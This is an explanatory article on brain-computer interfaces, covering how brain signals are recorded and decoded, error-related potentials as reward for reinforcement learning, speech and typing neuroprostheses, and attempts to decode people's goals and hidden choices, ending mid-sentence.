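# Brain signals as a source of intent and reward for machines

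## What must a machine do to act on a brain signal?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into an input for a machine, such as a cursor, a wheelchair, a speech synthesizer or a robot arm. Most BCI research has aimed to help people who cannot move or speak, for instance after a spinal cord injury or a stroke.

A paralysed woman wants her robot arm to reach for the tea on her left, but it starts towards the coffee on her right. Her brain activity could now help in two ways. She can try to move her own hand to the left, and a computer that detects the attempt can use it as a command to steer the arm left. Or she can simply watch, and her brain will still react to the mistake within about half a second. This reaction produces a voltage change on the scalp, called an error-related potential (ErrP), which the computer can use as an evaluation of what the arm has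 just done. The arm's software still has to find a better movement.

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, built something close to the second arrangement. Twelve volunteers watched a cursor, then a simulated robot arm, then a real one try to reach a target. The volunteers knew the target's location, but the device's controller did not have it. The researchers argue that commands require the user to learn to produce brain activity for every detail of a movement, which limits how complex the task can get. Evaluating the device's movements is less work for the user, but it requires a device that can learn.

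Commands came first. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz gave monkeys food when a single neuron in the motor cortex fired faster, and the monkeys learned to make it fire faster. Jacques Vidal coined the term "brain-computer interface" in 1973, according to *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026). In 1991 Jonathan Wolpaw's group described a system that moved a cursor up and down using a rhythm recorded from the scalp. In 2006 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported that a man with tetraplegia could move a cursor using an electrode array in his motor cortex. That paper often gets credit for the first cursor control from inside the human cortex, but Philip Kennedy's group had already done it with a simpler implant.

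### What the sensors pick up

Active neurons produce electrical currents and draw in oxygen-rich blood. Every common recording method measures one or the other. The currents and the magnetic fields around them appear at once, but the blood's oxygen signal peaks 3 to 6 seconds after the neurons become active.

Most of the figures in the table come from Jain and colleagues, *Brain Computer Interfaces, a Review* (Nicolas-Alonso and Gomez-Gil, 2012), and *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* (Feldman, Kacker and colleagues, 2026). *Linguistics and human brain* gives the spatial range for MEG, and *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* gives the timing for single neurons.

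| Method | What it measures | Delay or timing | Spatial detail | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltages on the scalp | Milliseconds to about 50 ms | About 1 cm or coarser | None |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields outside the head | Milliseconds | Millimetres to centimetres | None |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Blood oxygen in the outer cortex, by means of light | Lags by seconds | About 1 cm | None |
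| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Blood oxygen through the whole brain | Peaks after 3–6 s | A few millimetres | None |
| ECoG (electrocorticography) | Voltages on the surface of the cortex | A few milliseconds | About 1 mm | Surgeon opens the skull |
| Intracortical electrodes | Firing of single neurons or small groups | Under a millisecond | Single neurons (about 0.05 mm) | Surgeon opens the skull and inserts electrodes into the cortex |

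The skull and scalp weaken and blur the brain's voltages, so EEG is coarse. Jain and colleagues write that electrodes inside the skull get a signal-to-noise ratio roughly 100 times higher. An ECoG electrode still picks up the summed activity of about 500,000 neurons. An intracortical electrode can isolate one neuron but covers only a tiny patch of brain.

Practical constraints strongly influence which recording methods researchers use. MEG sensors need cooling to nearly −273 °C and a magnetically shielded room, so people won't be wearing them at home soon. EEG is cheap, portable and temporary, and Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, note that studies can recruit as many as thousands of people with it. Feldman and colleagues cite a count of 67 people worldwide who had taken part in trials of implanted BCIs as of 2024. That number should grow,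 as Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, describes the more advanced companies as moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials, which support regulatory approval. The Stentrode, a less invasive implant that Feldman and colleagues studied, is a stent with 16 electrodes that doctors thread through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. It spares the patient open brain surgery, but it sits in flowing blood and picks up the heartbeat along with brain signals.

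A delayed signal makes it harder to tell which action a person is evaluating. In the cursor experiment of Iturrate and colleagues, the cursor moved every 1.7 to 3 seconds. A blood-oxygen response to a bad move would peak after one to three further moves, so the computer would have to guess which move the person had objected to.

### From recording to decision

A BCI interprets the signal with a decoder, a statistical model that estimates something about a person (a movement, a word, a judgement) from recorded brain activity. The steps are much the same for any sensor, and the experiment with the robot arm illustrates them.

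The machine must first record the signal, in this case from 16 electrodes on the scalp, with 256 readings a second from each. It must then clean the signal. Filters removed the 50 Hz interference from power lines and kept only the slow part of the signal, between 1 and 10 Hz. Blinks and eye movements also produce voltages on the scalp, so the researchers asked the volunteers to save them for the rest periods. Next, the machine must extract features by reducing the stretch of signal after each event to a short list of numbers, such as the voltage at certain electrodes at certain moments.

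Researchers then calibrate the decoder by fitting it to one person's signals with labelled examples. Each volunteer watched about 350 movements, and at first a fixed 20% of them went away from the target. The researchers had set the targets, so they could label every movement as correct or wrong. They then searched for the combination of features that best separated the two groups. Calibration took 25 minutes on average. It may not last, because the relation between signal and meaning drifts over time.

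The designers must then test the decoder on data they did not use to fit it. A flexible model can nearly memorise its training examples, including their noise, so its score on them says little about how well it will handle new data. Iturrate and colleagues tested their decoder on new movements in real time. For the robot arms, they calibrated with targets above and below, then added targets to the left and right for the test. Because a person's eyes follow a moving device, the decoder might have been detecting eye movements instead of brain signals. To check, the researchers used the same features and classifier to try to tell the direction of movement. They got 49 to 52% right on average, no better than guessing.

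Only after all this does the machine act, by passing the decoder's output to whatever controls the device.

The labels chosen for a decoder determine what it can report. *Human in the collaborative loop* describes experiments in which people watched a robot arm pour liquid into a cup, with or without spilling it, and watched humanoid and non-humanoid robots try to grab a ball. From the EEG, the researchers could decode both whether the robot had made an error and which type of robot the person was looking at. Which of these a decoder reports depends on its labels.

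In the experiment by Iturrate and colleagues, a movement was "wrong" if it went away from the target the experimenter had assigned. A decoder trained on those labels can output only "correct" or "wrong". It cannot output "right cup, but too fast" or "either would do", and it will still produce one of its two labels if the woman at the table is thinking about her daughter when the arm moves.

### How good is a decoder?

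Iturrate and colleagues report average accuracies of 73.8%, 72.5% and 74.3% in their three experiments. Guessing between two equally common answers would be right half the time on average, which is the chance level. On a short test, lucky guesses can score somewhat higher, so the researchers set the threshold at 54 to 56%, and all but one volunteer in one of the experiments exceeded it.

Accuracy can be misleading when some answers are more common than others. If a device moves correctly 80% of the time, a decoder that ignores the EEG and always answers "correct" will be 80% accurate but never detect an error.

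Researchers often report an error decoder's sensitivity (or true positive rate), which is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity (or true negative rate), which is the share of correct actions it doesn't flag. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) had 15 people steer a robot arm by hand and froze the arm unexpectedly in 30% of the trials. The decoder reached a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 86.8%. If these are treated as rates per trial, 100 trials would produce about 21 correct alarms (out of 30 freezes) and about 9 false ones.

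If the arm is improved so that it freezes in only 5 trials out of 100, the same decoder will raise three or four genuine alarms and twelve or thirteen false ones. Most alarms are now wrong, though the decoder is as good as before. Anyone who uses an evaluative signal (brain activity that varies with how a person judges an event) to supervise a machine that rarely fails has to account for this high share of false alarms.

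Sensitivity and specificity also depend on a threshold. Many decoders produce a score, and the threshold is how high that score must be to count as an error. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly picked error scores higher than a randomly picked correct action. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not change with how common errors are, so it is useful for comparing studies. However, a working device has to run at one threshold, and a good AUC does not guarantee good results at that threshold.

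Bare accuracy percentages from different studies are hard to compare, so it would be rash to rank decoders by them. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews thirteen articles and finds average accuracies for ErrP detection between 54 and 87.2%. The lowest figure comes from a test with two participants. Where researchers programmed the robot's mistakes, its error rate was usually between 20 and 35%. All the work took place in laboratories.

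### Active, reactive and passive BCIs

BCIs also differ in what the person has to do, and the usual division on this basis comes from *Towards Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Zander and Kothe, 2011). In an active BCI, the person deliberately produces brain activity to control something. When the woman imagines moving her left hand, a rhythm of 8 to 12 Hz over her right motor cortex weakens, much as it would for a real movement, and the arm moves left.

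In a reactive BCI, the user directs her attention to a stimulus. If a light beside one cup flashes 12 times a second and a light beside another flashes 18 times a second, the EEG at the back of her head will show the frequency of the light she attends to.

A passive BCI uses brain activity that she produces without trying to control anything, such as signs of mental workload or her reaction to the arm's mistake. It can also change what happens on the table, but only active and reactive BCIs let her cause the change intentionally, as *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* points out.

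A person using a "passive" system still has to pay attention. Iturrate and colleagues told their volunteers to monitor the device and assess each movement as correct or incorrect. The review by Achanccaray and colleagues includes one study in which error responses were weaker under a high mental workload and another in which they were weaker when participants were bored.

### What the person wants

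Suppose the decoder makes no mistakes at all. It is still a question what it has found out about the woman.

Her attempted action is the movement she is trying to make now, which is to move her hand to the left. Her goal is the outcome she wants from that action, which is to drink the tea. Her preferences are how she ranks possible outcomes, including ones nobody is currently pursuing. She prefers tea to coffee and coffee to nothing, and presumably prefers a slow arm to a fast one that spills.

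A machine can't determine a person's goal from the movement alone, because someone moving left may want the tea or may want to push it out of the way. Knowing that the person is going for the tea today still doesn't reveal their preferences, since they may hate coffee or be happy with either cup.

Evaluations are also incomplete. If her brain reacts as the arm heads for the coffee, the computer can conclude that something was wrong, but not whether it was the cup, the speed, or just that the arm moved when she wasn't expecting it. Iturrate and colleagues note that there can be several ways to reach a target and that users may prefer some of them, but their labels covered only whether a movement went towards the target or away from it.

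### Learning from reward

An evaluation is useful only to a machine that can change its behaviour in response. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent (here, the program that controls the device) learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. The cursor experiment is a very simple case, with nine positions in a row and the target at one end. The *state* is the cursor's current position. An *action* is one step left or right. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action, and in this experiment it came from the decoder's reading of the volunteer's EEG. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At the start of every run, all available actions were equally likely.

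Iturrate and colleagues used an algorithm called Q-learning. It keeps a table of *Q-values*: Q(s, a) is the current estimate of how much reward the agent will collect in the long run if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best-looking actions from then on. After each step the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

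Suppose, for illustration, that the target is at the right end, all Q-values start at 0, α is 0.2, and the reward is −1 when the decoder reports an error and +1 otherwise. If the cursor steps left and the decoder detects the reaction in the volunteer's brain, the Q-value of "left" in that position drops to −0.2, and the policy will be more likely to choose "right" the next time the cursor is there. If the decoder misses the reaction, the Q-value rises to +0.2, and the policy will be more likely to choose "left" until later visits correct the value.

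A designer can often write down a reward for reaching a target, but nobody knows how to write one down for a helpful answer to a question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles such cases by using people's judgements to supply or shape the reward. In a common version, people see two answers from a language model and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict the picks. The standard assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Equal scores then mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means a probability of about 88%. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores, because people could not judge every answer it produces during training.

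The people in this procedure read both answers and deliberately choose one. If a brain signal replaced that choice, a decoder would have to infer the person's judgement before it could be used as a reward. The decoder would need its own labels and would produce misses and false alarms. An ErrP is also a response to one event, so a reward model that requires a preference between two answers would have to get the comparison from another source.

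## How well can a decoder recover the action a person is attempting?

A spinal cord injury interrupts the path from the brain to the muscles but leaves the motor cortex largely intact. When a person with this injury tries to move their hand to the left, neurons that used to drive that movement still fire. A decoder has to infer the attempted movement from this firing.

### From firing rates to movement

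Many neurons in the motor cortex fire faster for movements in some directions than in others. A common model gives each neuron a preferred direction and describes its firing rate as

rate = b + m · cos(θ − θ_p)

where θ is the direction of the movement, θ_p is the preferred direction, b is the neuron's average rate, and m sets how much direction matters. Take a neuron that prefers leftward movement, with b = 20 and m = 10 spikes per second. It fires 30 times a second when the woman tries to move left, 10 times when she tries to move right, and 20 times when she tries to move straight up or down. A rate of 25 is ambiguous, because it fits a movement 60 degrees above left as well as one 60 degrees below. A second neuron with a different preference resolves this. More neurons help further, since each one's firing is noisy.

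The simplest decoder is a weighted sum of the firing rates:

v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + c

Here v is the horizontal velocity, each r is one neuron's rate, and a second equation gives the vertical velocity. To find the weights, researchers ask the person to try to move a cursor to a series of targets. They assume she always aims straight at the current target, and choose the weights whose output best matches that aim.

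Velocity estimates jitter when each is based on only a few hundredths of a second of neural firing. Real movements are smoother, so a cursor moving at 10 cm/s will probably be moving at about the same speed a moment later. At each step, the Kalman filter therefore predicts the velocity from its previous estimate, estimates it again from the neurons, and averages the two, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance (expected squared error).

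Suppose the prediction is 10 cm/s with a variance of 4, and the neural estimate is 16 cm/s with a variance of 12. The weight on the neural estimate, called the gain, is

K = 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25

and the new velocity is 10 + 0.25 × (16 − 10) = 11.5 cm/s. Its variance is (1 − 0.25) × 4 = 3, which is lower than that of either estimate alone. Before the next update the filter raises the variance again, because the person may speed up or slow down in the meantime. A full filter does the same for both directions at once, with matrices in place of single variances.

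If the two variances were swapped, the gain would be 0.75 and the result 14.5 cm/s. The cursor would follow the neurons more quickly but shake more. With a low gain, it moves steadily but overshoots when the person tries to stop.

Newer decoders learn this kind of smoothing from data. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed a man known as T15, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He steered his computer's cursor with a linear decoder at first, and later with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. The training label for each moment was an arrow from the cursor to the target. The label became zero once the cursor touched the target, on the assumption that he was then trying to hold still.

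The researchers told T15 to attempt to move his right hand as if it held a mouse. He reported that over time he stopped thinking about the hand and moved the cursor by "intuition". The decoder kept working, although its labels described only where the cursor should go and never his hand.

### How much a choice conveys

Accuracy alone doesn't capture how useful a command is. A decoder that picks correctly among four cups 80% of the time is more useful than one that is 80% accurate with two. Wolpaw's group popularised a formula that puts both on one scale:

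B = log₂ N + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂[(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, P is the probability of decoding the right one, and B is the information per choice in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. At 80% accuracy, two options give 1 − 0.26 − 0.46 = 0.28 bits, and four give 2 − 0.26 − 0.78 = 0.96 bits. Two options at 80% carry much less than 0.8 bits because there is no way to tell which fifth of the answers are wrong. Multiplying B by the number of choices per minute gives an information rate, which allows comparison between a slow, accurate system and a fast, less accurate one.

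The formula assumes that all options are equally likely, that the decoder identifies each equally well, and that its errors are spread evenly across the remaining options. Those assumptions suit a grid of identical squares. On a grid of 14 by 14 tiles, T15's neural cursor reached 2.90 bits per second. An error-free selection from 196 tiles conveys 7.6 bits, so this rate corresponds to about one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. According to Card and colleagues, it matches the rates earlier studies achieved with electrodes in the hand area of the motor cortex, though T15's electrodes are in the speech area.

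Tile size greatly affects these rates. T15 reached only 0.80 bits per second when selecting the same small tiles with an eye tracker. On a 6 by 6 grid of larger tiles, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.59 bits per second compared with 1.67 for the neural cursor.

### From attempted handwriting to attempted speech

Typing by moving a cursor to one letter at a time is slow. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review, reports an average of 39 correct characters per minute for this method before 2021. In 2021, Francis Willett and colleagues decoded imagined handwriting instead. A man with a spinal cord injury imagined writing each letter with a pen, and a recurrent network turned activity in the hand area of his motor cortex into text. He reached 90 characters per minute at 94% accuracy, or over 99% after automatic correction.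 The researchers attributed this to brain activity being easier to tell apart for written letters than for cursor movements.

Decoding attempted speech offered more speed. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023), T12, a woman with ALS who could still make sounds but not intelligible words, tried to say sentences that appeared on a screen. Every 80 milliseconds, a recurrent network estimated the probability that she was attempting each of the 39 phonemes, the individual sounds of English.

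A language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is, helps turn those probabilities into words. Suppose the woman at the table attempts to say "a cup of tea", and the network gives the last word a 60% chance of being "key" and a 40% chance of being "tea". If the language model gives "tea" a probability of 0.2 after "a cup of" and "key" a probability of 0.0001, multiplying each word's two probabilities makes "tea" more than a thousand times as likely as "key". Real systems add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying them, and put a tunable weight on the language model. They also score whole sentences, so a later word can change the choice of an earlier one.

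The system decoded T12's attempted speech at 62 words per minute, which was 3.4 times the previous record but slower than the usual conversational rate of about 160. It got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. None of the test sentences had appeared in its training data, which eventually grew to 10,850 sentences.

### What the language model contributes

Willett and colleagues measured errors both before and after the language model, for sentences that T12 attempted to say aloud:

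| Test | Phonemes wrong before the language model | Words wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| 50-word vocabulary | 21.4% | 9.1% |
| 125,000-word vocabulary | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| 125,000 words, better language model applied afterwards | 19.7% | 17.4% |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because one wrong phoneme is enough to make a word wrong. If the network had a 19.7% chance of getting each phoneme wrong, independently of the others, it would get about 58% of four-phoneme words wrong. By this rough estimate, the first large-vocabulary language model corrected more than half of those words.

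The figure in the top row is low because that test used only 50 words, so a few correct phonemes were usually enough to identify the word, even though the network read the phonemes slightly worse. The researchers conclude that good performance is "not overly reliant on a language model", because the network often produced sensible phoneme sequences by itself. That is fair for phonemes, but the reliance looks considerable for whole words, which are what a listener needs.

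*iPhoneme (2026)*, a preprint, reanalyses speech data from T15 using a language model that covers sequences of phonemes instead of words. The system got 7.86% of phonemes wrong but 26.61% of words, close to the 28% given by the four-phoneme calculation. With word-level language models, T15's own system has reached word error rates of a few per cent, although on different tests.

Because language models produce fluent text, the mistakes they introduce during this repair work can be hard to spot. T15's system once displayed "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated only "mostly correct". Someone reading over his shoulder could not have known which word was wrong. Improbable sentences are also harder to decode correctly, because the language model favors likely sequences of words.

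### Two years with a speech implant

T15 received his implant in July 2023. It has 256 electrodes, twice as many as T12 had in useful places. Before the implant, he communicated at 6.8 words per minute through people who had learned to understand him. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the first eight months. On the first day, after 30 minutes of training data, the system got 0.44% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. The researchers excluded the first live test from the results because he cried with joy when his words appeared.

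On the second day of testing, the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and after another 1.4 hours of training data the error rate was 9.8%. It fell to 2.5% by the fifteenth session and was still 2.5% in the last five sessions, at a speed of 31.6 words per minute. In free conversation the error rate was 3.7%, but the researchers could calculate it only for the 78% of sentences where they could establish what the participant had meant to say.

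The 2026 study covers nearly two years. Once care partners could connect the equipment without a researcher present, T15 used the system for 9.5 hours a day on average. He accumulated more than 3,800 hours, including time when the system was on but idle, and produced 183,060 sentences at 56 words per minute. He kept a full-time job. Continual recalibration in the background helped make this possible.

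By his own ratings, 92% of those sentences were at least mostly correct. That total includes several different outcomes:

- 53.3% were exactly right straight away.
- 12.9% were right after he corrected them.
- 26.1% were "mostly correct", which to him meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right.

In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the system recognised over 99% of words when he tried to speak aloud, at 30.6 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, it recognised 96.5% at 49.7 words per minute. His sentences at home averaged 10.7 words. If the system recognised 96.5% of words and its errors were independent, about 68% of sentences of that length would be perfect, so the home figure of 53.3% suggests that the system did worse there than in the tests. Card and colleagues acknowledge the gap. Fatigue, speaking rate and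 topic all affected accuracy, and most of the home sentences came before a better decoder was introduced on day 600.

### Voices and keyboards

Text on a screen lacks the timing of conversation. T15's computer can read his sentences aloud in a copy of his old voice, but only after he has finished each one. Even with the newer decoder, finalizing a sentence took a median of 1.8 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the language models.

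Other systems synthesize speech while the person is still attempting it. Kaylo Littlejohn's group published one in 2025 that uses electrodes on the surface of the cortex and processes the signal in 80-millisecond pieces. The participant attempted to speak without making a sound. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces (2026)*, a review, reports that the system reached 47.5 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and that synthesized speech began about 1.1 seconds after the system detected an attempt to speak.

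The same review notes that each sentence in the 1,024-word test had appeared in the training data about seven times on average. T12's test was harder because all its sentences were new to her decoder. For reasons like this, the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does not pool scores across studies. It cites Littlejohn's system and another 2025 system, by Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues, as evidence that decoders can now turn attempted speech into continuous sound.

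Decoders have also restored typing without a cursor. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) showed two people with paralysis a standard keyboard and asked them to attempt three movements with each finger: reaching up, pressing down and curling in. Across ten fingers, this gave 30 characters. A recurrent network decoded the characters, and a language model that uses five words at a time corrected the output.

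The faster participant, who has a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*. He needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration. The other, who has ALS, reached 47 characters per minute. This gap matters because the results come from so few people. T12 and T15 are one participant each, and nobody knows yet how typical T15 is.

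News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the first person in a trial of Paradromics' Connexus, a speech implant with over 400 electrodes. A wire under her skin connects the implant to a wireless transmitter in her chest, so unlike T15, she has no plug through her scalp. The article doesn't include error rates.

### Typing without an implant

All of these systems require brain surgery. The strongest attempt to avoid it is Meta's Brain2Qwerty, first described in the preprint *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-five healthy volunteers read a short Spanish sentence, held it in memory and typed it without seeing the letters, while the researchers recorded their brain activity with MEG or EEG. Each recording lasted about an hour.

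Brain2Qwerty takes half a second of brain signal around each keypress and decodes it in three stages. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns across sensors and time, estimates which key the person pressed. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, revises the estimates using the rest of the sentence. A small language model then corrects the spelling, based on which letters tend to follow which in Spanish Wikipedia.

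In the preprint, the system got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Error rates were slightly lower in the *Nature Neuroscience* version, at 29% and 65%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. In the preprint, individual error rates ranged from 19% to 45% with MEG, while the best EEG participant had 61%. EEG output was rarely comprehensible. For example, the system decoded "la presencia de los tipos impone los retos" (the presence of the types imposes the challenges) as "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos", a meaningless string of real Spanish words.

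Much of the accuracy here also came from context. For correctly typed characters in the MEG data, the convolutional network alone had an error rate of 52%, and adding the transformer reduced it to 38%. The language model reduced the overall rate to 32%. It could also correct the volunteers' typing errors. When one volunteer typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", the system returned the intended sentence, "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" (the benefit outweighs the risks).

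A decoder given signal windows cut around each keypress might learn from typing rhythm instead of brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text (2026)* tested this by replacing the MEG signals with synthetic ones that kept the arrangement of the windows. Accuracy, averaged so that rare and common characters counted equally, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%. Guessing would score 3.45%, so timing explains very little of the result.

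Without such averaging in the preprint, always guessing the most frequent character would be right 14% of the time. With 29 possible characters, Wolpaw's formula would give 0.14 bits per keypress for that strategy. The formula's first assumption fails for ordinary text, so information rates for spelling need careful reading.

More data per person has helped since. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings (2026)*, Meta's report on a second version, used ten hours of MEG from each of nine people. Meta puts the average word error rate at 39%, still well above T12's 23.8% from 2023. T15's system has a far lower error rate than either. Accounts differ on whether Meta's system works live. Meta writes of decoding from "real-time" recordings, while The Next Web (2026) reports that the models produce nothing until the typing has finished.

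### What the decoders depend on

In all of these experiments, the person was trying to make a movement. Brain2Qwerty's mistakes show that its output closely follows that movement. It tended to confuse a letter with its neighbours on the keyboard, and it did much worse on characters that the volunteers had mistyped. T12's decoder likewise confused phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways. Inner speech, in which a person thinks words without trying to say them, involves no attempted movement.

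The electrodes also have to be in the right place. Surgeons put two of T12's four arrays in a motor area that controls the face and mouth, and two in part of Broca's area, which textbooks have long associated with producing speech. A simple classifier distinguished 33 face and mouth movements with 92% accuracy using signals from the first pair, but its accuracy stayed below 12% for movements, phonemes and words using signals from the second. Half of the electrodes contributed almost nothing, even though the surgeons had decades of research on the motor cortex to guide them.

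Finally, the decoders need labels, which come from the on-screen target for a cursor and from the prompted sentence for speech. T12's and T15's decoders can be trained with only the sentence, because the training method infers when each phoneme occurred. At home, T15 supplied new labels whenever he marked a sentence as correct. The first version of Brain2Qwerty, unlike these decoders, requires the time of each keypress for training. Lévy and colleagues point out that it therefore can't be trained on people who are completely paralysed, who are among those with the most to gain from it.

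## Can a decoder recover the outcome a person has in mind?

A decoder can steer the robot arm to the left-hand cup without any information about why the woman wants it. Researchers have looked for the reason beyond the motor cortex, and have recovered where someone plans to reach, a choice someone is keeping secret, and the rough meaning of a story. But in nearly every case, the experimenters knew in advance what there was to find.

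### The end point of a reach

The posterior parietal cortex sits between the brain's sensory and motor areas. Damage there can impair people's ability to rehearse a movement in their head, though it does not make them weak. In monkeys, one part of it, the parietal reach region, is active while the animal plans a reach, even in the dark and even if the animal then holds still. Its neurons represent where the target is in the visual scene without specifying how the arm will get there.

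Musallam (2004), in *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*, used this activity to place a cursor on a screen. Each session with the three monkeys began with real reaches. A target flashed for 0.3 seconds, and the monkey had to remember its position for more than a second before reaching for it. Later in the session, the decoder predicted the target from 0.9 seconds of activity during this waiting period. If the prediction was right, the cursor appeared at the target and the monkey got its reward without reaching. The researchers aborted any trial in which the hand moved.

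One monkey produced these results in three sessions. The last column applies Wolpaw's formula.

| Neurons | Targets | Correct | Chance | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in the parietal cortex | 4 | 64.4% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 8 in the parietal cortex | 6 | 63.6% | 16.7% | 0.79 |
| 16 in the premotor cortex | 8 | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.18 |

Results like those from parietal cortex took weeks to achieve. With four targets, accuracy started barely above chance, then rose by about half a percentage point per session in one monkey and by less than a tenth of a point in another. The decoder also worked when trained only on trials without a reach, which matters for people who can't reach.

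In some sessions the size of the cue indicated the reward the monkey could earn, which varied in type (juice or water), amount or probability. The researchers used activity in the same region to decode whether the monkey expected the better or the worse reward, and were right 84.7% of the time (chance was 50%). They decoded both the target and the expected reward correctly 51.2% of the time (chance was 12.5%). The target was easier to decode when the monkey expected the better reward, so a device of this kind might work worse when its user cares less about the result.

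The "goal" that the decoder recovered in this experiment was only one of a few places on a screen, which the experimenter had picked. For the woman at the table, the equivalent would be the position of the cup, but her goal is to drink the tea.

Aflalo, Kellis and colleagues (2015), in *Decoding motor imagery from the posterior parietal cortex of a tetraplegic human*, came a little closer to recovering an outcome. Their participant, EGS, had been paralysed in all four limbs for ten years. One of his parietal neurons fired when he imagined moving his hand to his mouth, but not when he imagined moving it to his chin or ear, although the movements are similar. The neuron might represent eating or drinking, but it is only one cell, and the researchers didn't ask EGS to imagine food.

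In the main task, the researchers showed EGS a target, removed it, and asked him to imagine reaching for it after a delay. On some trials they also hid the cursor, so that what he saw could not explain the activity. Of 124 neurons with a spatial preference, 19% represented only the target, 54% only the path, and 27% both. Thirty neurons were enough to classify the target correctly more than 90% of the time. Information about the target appeared within 190 milliseconds of the cue and lasted through the delay. A robot arm given the target could compute the path itself, so the user would not have to steer.

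However, planning signals do not cleanly separate the target from the movement. In *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, a 2025 study, two monkeys used a BCI to move a cursor to remembered corners of a virtual cube. As they learned to control the cursor, planning activity in frontal and parietal areas came to encode the adapted commands. If those areas represented only the target, their activity should not have depended on the command needed to reach it.

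### Secret choices

Many goals, unlike the target of a reach, have no location in space that a neuron can represent. In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) asked eight volunteers in an fMRI scanner to secretly decide whether to add or subtract two numbers. The numbers appeared after a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds. Two seconds later, the volunteers saw four possible answers, including the sum and the difference, and pressed a button to select one, which revealed the task they had chosen. The answers appeared in random positions, so the volunteers could not prepare a particular finger movement during the delay.

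The researchers then trained a classifier on the pattern of activity inside each of many small spheres in the brain images. The most accurate classifier used a sphere in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It identified the choice 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true accuracy may be slightly lower, because the best result from many locations tends to be partly due to luck.

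This result is good evidence that the area represents the choice, but it would make a poor command. By Wolpaw's formula it conveys 0.13 bits. Suppose the woman has tea nine mornings out of ten, and a decoder that is right 71% of the time for either drink reports "coffee". The probability that she wants coffee is

(0.1 × 0.71) / (0.1 × 0.71 + 0.9 × 0.29) = 0.21

A goal decoder is useful only if it predicts what a person wants better than a decent guess based on their habits. If someone usually wants tea, for example, a robot that always brings tea could be right more often than one that follows the decoder.

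According to Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, John-Dylan Haynes himself said that the result could not lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers must first observe people thinking each kind of thought they want to decode.

His group then tried to predict choices before people were aware of making them. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), volunteers watched a stream of letters, pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, and remembered which letter was on the screen when they decided. They reported making 88.6% of their decisions in the last second before the press. But fMRI patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted which button they would choose 7 seconds before the decision. Because the blood signal lags behind neural activity, the activity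 itself came up to 10 seconds before the decision.

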